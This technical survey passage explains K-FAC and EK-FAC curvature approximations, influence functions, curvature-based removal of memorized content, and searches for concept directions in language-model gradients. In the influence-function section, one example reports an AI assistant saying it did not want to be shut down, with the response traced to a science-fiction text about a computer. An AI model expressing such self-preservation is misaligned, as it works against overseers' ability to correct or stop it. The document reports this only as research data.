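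The δ in the Fisher matrix is computed with labels drawn from the model's own predictions, so it differs from the training error. Suppose the model gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, and the training text says "Paris". The training error at the "Barcelona" logit is 0.9, and its square is 0.81. The Fisher matrix uses the label "Barcelona" 90% of the time, with an error of −0.1, and "Paris" 10% of the time, with an error of 0.9. The average error is zero and the average squared error is 0.09. These statistics describe how sensitive the model's predictions are rather than the mistakes it made on the training text.

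Martens and Grosse found that one extra backward pass with sampled labels was enough for a good estimate. Using the training labels would save that pass but give a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, warn that using this matrix can harm optimization even in simple problems.

### From an outer product to a Kronecker product

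The Kronecker product A ⊗ B replaces each entry of A with that entry times the whole matrix B. For two vectors, x ⊗ δ is a long column with x₁δ at the top, then x₂δ, and so on. These blocks are the columns of δxᵀ, so stacking the columns of a per-example gradient gives

g = x ⊗ δ.

Kronecker products multiply factor by factor, which means that

ggᵀ = (x ⊗ δ)(x ⊗ δ)ᵀ = (xxᵀ) ⊗ (δδᵀ).

The part of the Fisher matrix that belongs to one layer, called its block, is therefore the average of (xxᵀ) ⊗ (δδᵀ). K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages,

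F ≈ C ⊗ S,

where C is the input second-moment matrix and S is the average of δδᵀ. For the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ, this amounts to

average of (δᵢxⱼδₖxₗ) ≈ average of (xⱼxₗ) × average of (δᵢδₖ).

The approximation is exact if products of inputs are uncorrelated with products of errors.

The saving is enormous. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block has a trillion entries, while C and S have two million between them. Inverting a matrix takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the cube of its width, so the cost falls from about 10¹⁸ operations to about 2 × 10⁹. The inverse of C ⊗ S is C⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, and multiplying a flattened gradient by it gives the same result as multiplying the gradient matrix by one inverse on each side. The step is

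ΔW = −η S⁻¹GC⁻¹.

For a single input, the K-FAC update equals −η(S⁻¹δ)(C⁻¹x)ᵀ. It still has rank one, and K-FAC corrects each factor separately. The input factor, C⁻¹x, has the same form as in ROME.

C and S may have eigenvalues close to zero, whose inverses would be huge. Second-order methods therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix to the curvature matrix, a step called damping. Adding this multiple to C ⊗ S would destroy the product form, so Martens and Grosse add one multiple to C and another to S. They also ignore most connections between layers. Their simplest version treats every layer separately, and a more accurate one links each layer to its neighbours. Each update takes only a few times as much computation as a plain gradient step, and on standard benchmarks the method could be much faster overall than well-tuned SGD with momentum.

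### What the two averages leave out

A single weight with a single input shows what can go wrong. In each row of the table, the two pairs are equally likely.

| Possible pairs (x, δ) | Average of x² | Average of δ² | K-FAC's value | True average of x²δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (2, 2) or (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

In the first row, the input is zero whenever there is an error, so the gradient δx is always zero. In the second, large inputs and large errors always occur together. K-FAC gives 4 in both cases, because the separate averages are the same. (With sampled labels, the errors for each input must average to zero. Giving each nonzero error a random sign satisfies this without changing any number in the table.)

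K-FAC loses the same information in larger layers. Suppose a prompt about Messi gives the input (1, 0) and a prompt about the Space Needle gives (0, 1). Let the error (1, 0) concern football and the error (0, 1) concern Seattle, again with random signs. If Messi is paired with football and the Space Needle with Seattle, only the weights W₁₁ and W₂₂ receive a gradient. If we swap the errors, only W₁₂ and W₂₁ do. But C and S are both half the identity matrix in either case, so K-FAC assigns the same curvature, ¼, to all four weights. From C and S alone, we can tell which directions the inputs and errors used, but not whether Messi was paired with football or with Seattle.

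Martens and Grosse call the replacement a major approximation and doubt that it would become exact under any realistic assumptions. They show that its error is zero if the inputs and errors are jointly Gaussian. The argument requires labels sampled from the model, so that each input's errors average to zero. This makes x and δ uncorrelated, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent. Martens and Grosse know of no reason why the inputs and errors in real networks should be close to Gaussian. In a small digit classifier, however, K-FAC reproduced the coarse structure of the exact matrix, and the size of its error was close to what they predicted from how far the inputs and errors departed from a Gaussian distribution.

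### EK-FAC's correction

Each unit eigenvector v of C is a direction in the layer's input space, and its eigenvalue is the average of (v·x)². Each unit eigenvector u of S is a direction in the space of errors, and its eigenvalue is the average of (u·δ)². Combining them gives the eigenvectors of K-FAC's matrix. Each is an outer product uvᵀ, and K-FAC's estimate of its curvature is

average of (u·δ)² × average of (v·x)².

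George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, keep these directions but measure the curvature along each one directly, as the

average of (u·δ)²(v·x)².

This is EK-FAC, or eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC. It gets both scalar examples right, with values of 0 and 8, because a single weight has only one direction to measure. George and colleagues prove that no other values for these directions come closer to the exact matrix, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. EK-FAC therefore never fits worse than K-FAC by this measure, but they point out that a better fit doesn't guarantee a better step. Gradient Atoms, a method that searches many gradients for shared directions, uses EK-FAC.

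The correction can't fix wrong directions. In the Messi example, any two perpendicular axes are valid eigenvectors of C and S, because both matrices are multiples of the identity. With the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), EK-FAC recovers the exact matrix and distinguishes the two pairings. With the axes (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, it gives ¼ in every direction for both pairings, just as K-FAC does, because it ignores the correlations between directions. The exact Fisher matrix contains those correlations, but it also loses information, because it averages over examples and because g and −g contribute the same ggᵀ.

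Text adds another difficulty because each gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. The Fisher block for T tokens would be T times that of a single token if the terms were independent, and T² times if they were identical. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) expect the scaling to vary by direction, with grammatical roles closer to the independent case and the topic of a text correlated across many tokens. They compute C and S as if tokens were independent, then use the full summed gradients to measure the curvature in each direction. Storing these corrected values takes extra memory, and for a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, EK-FAC stores 5.25 times as many numbers in total as the matrix itself.

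### Comparing two gradients

The inner product (x·x′)(δ·δ′) from the first section also measures how similar two per-example gradients are. The cosine similarity of the gradients is the product of the cosine similarities of the inputs and the errors, so nearly identical inputs with a cosine of 0.9 and almost unrelated errors with a cosine of 0.1 give gradients with a cosine of only 0.09. Two gradients are similar only if the inputs and errors are both similar or both point in nearly opposite directions, since two negative cosines have a positive product.

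Two copies of the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", one with the target "Paris" and the other with "Barcelona", have the same x at the final token. If the model gives probability only to those two answers, the errors at the output point in opposite directions, so the similarity between the gradients there is negative. The two examples would look identical if we compared only their activations.

For longer texts, the formula becomes a sum over every pair of tokens, one from each text:

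Σₛ Σₜ (xₛ·x′ₜ)(δₛ·δ′ₜ).

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if its training data contained one more copy of some example. The method comes from statistics in the 1970s. Near a minimum of the loss, adding an example with gradient g′ moves the weights by approximately −H⁻¹g′/N, where H is the Hessian and N is the number of training examples. If g is the gradient of the loss on some answer of interest, the log-probability of that answer rises in proportion to

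gᵀH⁻¹g′.

This is the inner product from before with a curvature correction in the middle. If we approximate H by C ⊗ S, the result for one token in each text is

(xᵀC⁻¹x′)(δᵀS⁻¹δ′).

The correction reduces the weight of directions that most examples share. In the ROME section's example, the inputs (2, 1) and (2, −1) are equally common, and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The ordinary dot product of the two inputs is 3, because both have a large first entry. The corrected product is 4/4 − 1/1 = 0, so the shared first entry no longer makes them look similar.

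The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best solution, which is not how people train large networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore use the Gauss–Newton matrix with damping and reinterpret the formula as approximating what would happen if training continued from the final weights with the example added. This continued training would penalize changing the model's predictions on other data or moving far from those weights. The formula doesn't estimate the result of training a new model from scratch, and they expect it to miss large reorganizations of a network.

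On small datasets and an 810-million-parameter language model, they compared several estimates with the result of solving this modified training problem. EK-FAC's estimates correlated with that result about as well as those from LiSSA, a much slower iterative method, and better than plain inner products of gradients. The texts with the highest plain inner products had no noticeable connection to the question, while those that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with it.

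### Searching with compressed gradients

Once the EK-FAC statistics are ready, most of the remaining compute goes to the gradients of the training texts. Calculating these for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining the model, and a separate search for every question would repeat that work each time. Grosse and colleagues instead compute each training gradient once and compare it with the corrected gradients for many questions, all of which they must hold in memory.

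Before the correction, a question's gradient has a rank no higher than its number of tokens. EK-FAC divides each component of the gradient by its own number, and like Adam's entry-by-entry rescaling, this can raise the rank. Grosse and colleagues found that they could still replace each corrected matrix with a rank-32 approximation and introduce only negligible error in the influence scores. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, this reduces 100 million numbers to about 640,000. If the approximation is Σₖ aₖbₖᵀ, a training token's score is

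Σₖ (aₖ·δ)(bₖ·x),

so the comparison needs only 32 pairs of dot products and never has to build that token's gradient matrix.

They applied the method to the feed-forward layers of models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential texts only shared short strings of words with this answer. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer named Hal asks its crew to stay. Influence was spread over many texts. For a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the texts they searched supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question.

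They also found that a text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Reversing the order reduced its influence to almost nothing. The factorisation may explain why. At the token just before the answer, x contains information about the prompt and δ promotes the answer. In the reversed text, x contains information about the answer and δ promotes the prompt, so neither factor matches. ROME and MALMEN edits also work in only one direction.

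A training gradient is a sum over tokens, so the influence score is also a sum of contributions from each token. These contributions are hard to interpret because the x at a token depends on earlier tokens and the δ depends on later ones. In a text about "President George Washington", the token with the largest contribution may be "President", because that is where the model learns to predict "George". Grosse and colleagues learned little from the sign of a token's contribution.

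### How much do the approximations matter?

Later results for language models have been less encouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The researchers blame errors in approximating the inverse curvature and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. Their most basic objection, which a better curvature matrix wouldn't address, is that a change in a model's weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

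Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, examined the approximations one at a time. They trained networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian, using 1,617 eight-by-eight-pixel images of handwritten digits. To measure attribution quality, they retrained the network 50 times on each of 100 random halves of the training data, for a total of 5,000 networks per setting. They then checked whether the influence scores correctly ranked the effects of these training sets.

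More accurate curvature generally gave better attributions. The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix did best, followed by Gauss–Newton with the links between layers removed, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table breaks down the gap between the exact Hessian and K-FAC for an eight-layer network after 10, 100 and 1,000 passes through the data. The figures are percentages of the total added error and of the total loss in attribution quality.

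| Approximation | Error: 10 | Error: 100 | Error: 1,000 | Quality lost: 10 | Quality lost: 100 | Quality lost: 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton instead of the Hessian | 4 | 3 | 0 | 72 | 19 | 5 |
| Removing links between layers | 7 | 13 | 8 | 13 | 26 | 47 |
| EK-FAC within each layer | 30 | 27 | 51 | −2 | 30 | 9 |
| K-FAC's curvature values instead of EK-FAC's | 60 | 58 | 41 | 18 | 24 | 39 |

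The negative figure means that attribution improved slightly at that step. Multiplying separate averages, as K-FAC does, usually added more error than any other approximation. But it never accounted for more than 46% of the loss in attribution quality in any setting Hong and colleagues report, so their breakdown doesn't support their conclusion that it caused most of the loss. Early in training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix added only 4% of the error but caused 72% of the loss. The differences between methods shrank as training went on, so the figures in the later columns are shares of a smaller gap.

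Depth made every approximation less accurate. In deeper networks, EK-FAC's directions matched those of the exact matrix less closely, and rescaling cannot fix this. Hong and colleagues did not test transformers, but they cite ASTRA, a 2025 method that uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative calculation of the inverse and gives more accurate attributions than EK-FAC alone.

### Separating memorized content from general skills

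K-FAC's directions u and v can also be used to split up the weights, because any weight matrix W is a sum of the outer products uvᵀ, each multiplied by uᵀWv. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) rank these components by K-FAC's curvature estimate, keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

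They expect memorized content to be among the deleted components, although earlier research associates memorization with high curvature. A small change to certain weights can sharply raise the loss on a single memorized example. But those weights differ from example to example, while many examples depend on the same general skills. Suppose each of 1,000 examples has a curvature of 100 along its own private direction and 1 along a direction they all share. Averaged over all 1,000 examples, the curvature is 0.1 along each private direction and 1 along the shared one.

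Merullo and colleagues estimated C and S for OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, from about 20 million tokens. In one feed-forward layer, the half of the input directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. This comparison used only the eigenvectors of C, so it concerns x and not δ.

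They then edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of three layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature. The next table shows how often the model still recited a memorized passage exactly. BalancedSubnet is an earlier method that trains on a list of passages to forget. The list did not include the historical quotes. The SVD edit needs no data and deletes components with small singular values.

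| Model and edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotes recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

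K-FAC removed far more of the quotes than BalancedSubnet did, but on the 7B model a plain SVD did almost as well, so those results are weak evidence that the directions have to come from K-FAC. Its advantage is clearer on the 1B model and on an image classifier that had memorized wrong labels for some of its training images. Both edits reduced the share of wrong labels the classifier repeated from 81.6% to 3.5%, but it gave the correct label for 66.5% of those images after the K-FAC edit, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit. Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose which layers to change, so none of the edits was entirely unsupervised.

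The K-FAC edit affected some abilities much more than others. The 7B model kept 95–106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept only 74–86% on questions that required it to recall facts and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model still recalled most facts of common kinds, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorized arithmetic or calculates it with directions that little else uses.

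This ranking measures how widely the model uses a direction, not whether the model memorized something. Like K-FAC, it also ignores whether input and error directions occur together, because Merullo and colleagues rank each component by the product of two separate averages. If an input direction and an error direction are both common but never occur together, the edit keeps their outer product even though no example produced a gradient along it.

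## Do gradients from many examples share directions that correspond to concepts?

A per-example gradient pairs one input pattern with one change to the output, but a concept is a regularity across many inputs. The gradient for 20 + 80 contains whatever helps the model answer that problem, and nothing in the matrix separates the part that concerns addition from the part that concerns those two numbers. To find the addition part, a researcher has to look for what the gradients of many sums have in common.

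### How a shared direction arises

Suppose the inputs from a set of examples share a part m, and each also has a part aᵢ of its own. Likewise, the errors share a part n and each has its own part bᵢ. The gradient for example i is then

(n + bᵢ)(m + aᵢ)ᵀ = nmᵀ + naᵢᵀ + bᵢmᵀ + bᵢaᵢᵀ.

Only nmᵀ appears in every gradient. Suppose all these vectors have length one and those on each side are mutually orthogonal. Any two inputs then have a cosine similarity of ½, as do any two errors, so two gradients have a similarity of ¼. Averaging 100 gradients keeps nmᵀ at full size and shrinks the other terms. The average has a cosine similarity of about 0.985 with nmᵀ, compared with 0.5 for each single gradient.

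Averaging can therefore produce a direction that no single example's gradient has. This is useful if nmᵀ represents the concept, but the algebra doesn't guarantee that it does. A layer's inputs tend to share an average vector whatever the text is about, and m may be only that vector. The examples may also come from two unrelated groups, and then the average lies between the two groups' directions and represents neither group.

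We should say a gradient direction corresponds to a concept only if it recurs across varied examples of the concept, is weak or absent in other examples, and changes the related behaviour without changing much else when added to the weights.

### Gradient Atoms

In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) looked for shared directions without choosing concepts in advance. Rosser fine-tuned the language model Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instruction-response pairs, with tasks including arithmetic, grammar correction, classification, code and creative writing. The fine-tuning used rank-8 LoRA on two of the attention matrices in each of the model's 34 layers, which gave 136 small matrices with 2.2 million trainable weights in total.

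Each document's gradient has 2.2 million numbers. Rosser kept its components along the top 50 EK-FAC directions in each matrix, which left 6,800 numbers, and divided each by the square root of the curvature in its direction. The dot product of two such lists is gᵀF⁻¹g′ within the retained directions, so two documents are close if they have a strong positive influence on each other, as measured by an influence function.

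Rosser then scaled every list to length one and used dictionary learning to approximate it as

ĝᵢ ≈ Σⱼ cᵢⱼdⱼ,

where the 500 directions dⱼ are the atoms and a penalty makes most of the coefficients cᵢⱼ zero. At the chosen penalty, a typical atom had nonzero coefficients for about 100 documents. With a penalty ten times smaller, the figure was about 2,500, or half the dataset, and the atoms blended unrelated patterns. With a penalty ten times larger, every coefficient was zero.

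Rosser measured each atom's coherence by averaging the cosine similarities between the original gradients of the 20 documents that used it most. Only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1, and five scored above 0.5. The most coherent atom (0.725) came from questions with short factual answers. The other four covered grammar correction (0.672), classification with yes/no answers (0.647), easy sums (0.643) and classification with several categories (0.614). Rosser regards most of the 500 as noise or overly broad mixtures.

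The coherent atoms correspond to kinds of task rather than topics. Factual questions about science and history can share an atom, while bulleted and numbered lists have separate ones. Grammar correction appears in three atoms and code generation in five. Two atoms correspond to replies such as "Please provide the input", which the model gives when an instruction refers to text that is missing.

The method may make this result more likely. The training data consist of tasks that look labelled, and Rosser expects that more natural text might give different atoms. The projection also keeps only the top directions, which may discard much of what is specific to a few documents, since Merullo and colleagues linked low-curvature input directions to memorized passages.

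Coherence is also hard to interpret. The similarity of two single-token gradients is the product of two similarities, so an atom can have low coherence without being noise. An atom can also have high coherence while mixing unrelated things. If the 20 documents came from two unrelated groups of ten, with identical gradients inside each group, 90 of the 190 pairs would match perfectly and the coherence would be 0.47. The ninth most coherent atom, at 0.298, is a mixture of code, translation and operations on sets.

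### Steering with atoms

Rosser converted five atoms back into weight changes and added them to the model at five strengths, in both directions. He tested each atom on 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour, and used a simple pattern matcher to count how often the behaviour appeared. The table gives the highest and lowest rates among the ten settings.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unsteered | Highest | Lowest |
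|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is the best evidence here. The share grew steadily with the strength of the change, and a model that was only damaged would be unlikely to start writing bullet points. Coherence did not predict how well an atom steered. The atom for bulleted lists is among the least coherent of the five, and the one for yes/no answers is the most coherent.

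The falls are less convincing, because almost any large enough change to the weights will stop a model from producing a particular format. At high strengths, the yes/no atom made the model incoherent, and the atom for missing input removed its behaviour by making the model reply "Okay." Rosser did not compare the atoms with random directions of the same length. This control mattered in Xu's experiments, where random dimensions sped up learning as much as the chosen ones. To guard against damage, Drechsel and Herbold allowed only interventions that kept a general language-modelling score at 99% or more of its original value. The smallest increases in the table, of one and five points, could also be due to chance, because each is the best of ten settings on 100 questions.

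Rosser treats each gradient as one long list of numbers and never examines δ and x separately. But each EK-FAC direction is an outer product uvᵀ, so a document's component along it is the sum of (u·δ)(v·x) over the tokens. For each adapter matrix, an atom is a weighted sum of 50 such outer products, so one could examine which inputs it responds to and how it changes the output. Rosser instead named the atoms by reading the 20 documents that used each one most.

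### Tracing weight changes to words

*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* (2023) describes an experiment that started from individual weights. The researchers used SGD to train three-layer language models with 12.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text. They first recorded one change per batch, but could see no relation between those changes and the texts in the batch. They then recorded how much each training text changed every weight outside the embedding and output matrices, which produced 882 gigabytes of data.

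At each step they kept only the largest changes, covering about 0.13% of the model's weights. For each weight, they collected the texts that produced its large changes and looked for words that were unusually common in them. The texts for one weight contained "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer" six to ten times as often as the training data did.

The selected weights often came from the same column of a matrix. We would expect this from the outer product, because a text that makes xⱼ large can produce large changes throughout column j. The researchers therefore grouped the weights by neuron. To test each neuron, they set its weights to zero and checked whether the model's predictions of the associated words changed.

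One neuron in the last layer had changed sharply on texts containing "war", "church" and "storm". Removing it changed the prediction in 56% of the 232 places where the model predicted "war" with the neuron, without it, or both. The researchers could not have found this neuron from activations alone, because it was not among the most or least active neurons for "war".

The label "war neuron" is still misleading. In the published examples, the model predicts "war" only after the neuron is removed, even in a sentence about a wash basin, so the neuron normally made "war" less likely there. Removing it also changed 57% of the 74 predictions involving "film", a word the method had not linked to it. Removing a supposed sports neuron changed 13–14% of predictions of "season", "league" and "game", and also of "forces". Both neurons affect words outside their supposed concepts, so they fail the test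 that a concept should be absent elsewhere.

The method selected 46 neurons and linked 23 of them, all in the last layer, to particular words. It failed in the early layers. Removing one first-layer neuron changed the predictions of 330 different words, only eight of which the method had associated with it. The researchers suggest that early neurons build features for later layers to use, so they relate to output words indirectly. They also found no link between training texts and the behaviour of attention heads.

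### When a concept is spread over many neurons

Looking for large changes to single neurons assumes that each concept has its own neuron. Suppose instead that a concept is an input direction of length one, spread equally over 100 neurons. A gradient step then changes each of the 100 columns by a tenth as much as it would change a single dedicated column. The effect on the layer's output for that input is the same, but a search for outliers would miss the spread-out concept. The 2023 researchers raise this objection themselves.

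Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, avoid the assumption by learning the directions. For each input, they compute the gradient of the difference between the model's output on that input and its output on another, randomly chosen input. They then learn a set of low-rank weight directions so that combining a few of them approximates each gradient.

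The researchers first tested the method on a network that represents five features with two hidden neurons, so some features must share neurons. The method found one direction per feature. Moving the weights along a direction mainly changed the outputs for inputs that contained its feature, and it had small effects on overlapping features. These directions pass all three tests, but the researchers had designed this network's features.

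In an attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories, 100 directions left a reconstruction error of 40%. Chrisman and colleagues could interpret most of the directions from the texts they affected most. One direction was related to predicting "you" after "Thank". They did not report using the directions to steer the language model.

### Shared answers and shared concepts

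The most coherent atoms may also be the easiest to find. Documents with the same answers have similar errors near the output, whatever the model has learned, because each error contains the target's embedding. "Yes" and "no" are among the most repetitive answers. Gradients from short answers also sum over fewer unrelated tokens. The atom for essays and other long texts has a coherence of only 0.154. Rosser acknowledges that the steering tests measured surface formatting rather than deeper changes in behaviour.

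Earlier work met the same problem. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) took 10,000 next-token predictions that a 19-million-parameter model had made correctly and confidently, and grouped them by the cosine similarity of their gradients. Most clusters involved a single target token, as we would expect from the formula for δ, although the paper reports that the predictions in a cluster usually shared a reason as well as a token. A cluster of number sequences is better evidence, because its examples called for many different numbers and shared only the rule of continuing the sequence. The paper did not test any cluster by changing the weights, and it concedes that assigning each prediction to a single skill is probably unrealistic.

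Similar texts do not necessarily produce similar gradients. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences and found little correlation between the similarity of their text embeddings and that of their LoRA gradients in Llama 2-7B. The paper also clustered the gradients from a mixture of finance questions, children's stories, code and mathematics. Some clusters covered a single subject, but another combined programming terms such as "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate".

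Sridharan and colleagues used the gradient clusters to train a separate LoRA adapter for each group, with a small classifier to choose between them. On the mixed data, this reached 59.1% accuracy, compared with 53.3% for clusters based on text embeddings, 48.1% for one adapter trained on everything and 38.3% for random clusters. The gradient clusters evidently group examples that are useful to learn together. But a useful group can contain several concepts, and the researchers did not look for a single direction shared by all the examples in a group.

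### Directions that exist before training

Gradients of a network's outputs, unlike gradients of its loss, do not depend on the target. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) computes the inner product of these gradients for every pair of examples and arranges the results in a matrix called the empirical neural tangent kernel. Each eigenvector of this matrix gives every example a score, and Lin compares these scores with known features.

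One test used a small network trained to add two numbers modulo 29. After training, such a network represents the numbers as sines and cosines of different frequencies. The first 56 eigenvectors closely matched the sines and cosines for the two separate inputs, and the next 56 matched those for their sum and difference.

The match with the separate inputs was already there before training. For the first layer, the kernel contains the factor x·x′, the dot product that appears whenever we compare two outer products. Given how the network encodes its inputs, this factor is zero unless two problems have the same number in the same position, and that regularity is enough to produce the waves. The match with the sum started small and grew fastest around the time the network began to solve unseen problems. A shared direction can therefore come from the data and the network's design, and comparing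 the trained network with the untrained one shows what training added.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the change in loss during training by example and by direction in weight space, then groups examples whose loss falls suddenly at the same time along the same direction. Some of these groups correspond to recognizable skills whose sudden improvements don't show up in the overall loss.

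Lin also examined Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, on 1,024 passages from children's stories. For each of 14 grammatical features of the predicted next word, such as whether it was a plural or a past-tense verb, Lin picked the best of the top 25 kernel directions in each layer. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA) of the activations, which finds the directions in which they vary most. The score is the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The kernel directions scored higher than the baseline on 13 of the 14, with 0.80 against 0.72 for plurals and 0.994 against 0.964 for nouns. Lin calls these results correlational because no experiment tested whether the directions change what the model does.

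### Using the two factors separately

None of these searches asks which inputs a shared direction responds to and, separately, how it changes the output. One way to do so would be to write each factor as a sparse combination of learned features,

x ≈ Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ and δ ≈ Σⱼ bⱼdⱼ,

so that

δxᵀ ≈ Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ dⱼfᵢᵀ.

Each term would pair an input feature with a change to the output. If five features were active on each side, a gradient would have 25 such terms. A researcher could then count how often each pair recurs across examples. Sparse autoencoders already provide features for activations, but the errors would need their own dictionary, because the directions in which activations vary may differ from those the loss is sensitive to.

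*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for the error side in image generators. It generates many images from one prompt, such as "A picture of a cat". For pairs of these images, it calculates how the embedding of "cat" would have to change to move the model's output from one image towards the other. This gradient is a backpropagated error for a single vector, with no input factor. *ELROND* collects 10,000 such gradients and decomposes them with PCA or a sparse autoencoder.

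On artificial images of shapes, where the attributes that could vary were known, the method recovered 94–97% of the correct subspace, but for one shape about a quarter of what it found lay outside that subspace. In a large image model, moving an embedding along a discovered direction changed the image about three times as much as moving it the same distance in a random direction. Some directions had no clear interpretation. All the gradients for a concept come from the same prompt, so the directions describe variations within a concept such as "cat" rather than something shared by different texts.

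Drechsel and Herbold found activations better for detecting concepts in language models and gradients better for changing behaviour. Timing may partly explain this. Just before the model predicts "he" or "she", the activations are the same for either target, so an activation-based method has to measure the contrast after the pronoun has entered the text. The errors already differ before the pronoun, where an intervention has to act. Timing does not seem to explain everything, because choosing sparse-autoencoder features from the earlier position raised their average effect on the target's probability only from 0.050 to 0.075, far below the gradient methods. Drechsel and Herbold also built a hybrid that detects a concept from activations and changes it with a direction learned from weight gradients. It generally improved on similar encoder-decoder methods that used only one signal, but did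 not consistently beat simple averages.

### Concepts chosen in advance

The three tests are easier to apply when the researcher names the concept first. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) trained its one-number summary of the gradient on sentences where a name determines whether the next pronoun is "he" or "she". Across seven language models, gradients for the two pronouns fell near opposite ends of the summary's scale. Gradients for unrelated words mostly fell near the middle, although the training data had not included such words. Adding the learned direction to the weights changed the models' gender bias, and Drechsel and Herbold report that the models kept their other abilities.

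This comes closer to meeting all three conditions than the unsupervised searches. The separation of "he" from "she" is weak evidence by itself, because the target word helps determine the gradient. The unrelated words and the change in behaviour are stronger evidence. Examples from outside the two chosen classes show that a direction may not match its label. Directions trained to separate texts about Black and White people often placed texts about Asian people with those about Black people, so they seem to distinguish White from non-White.
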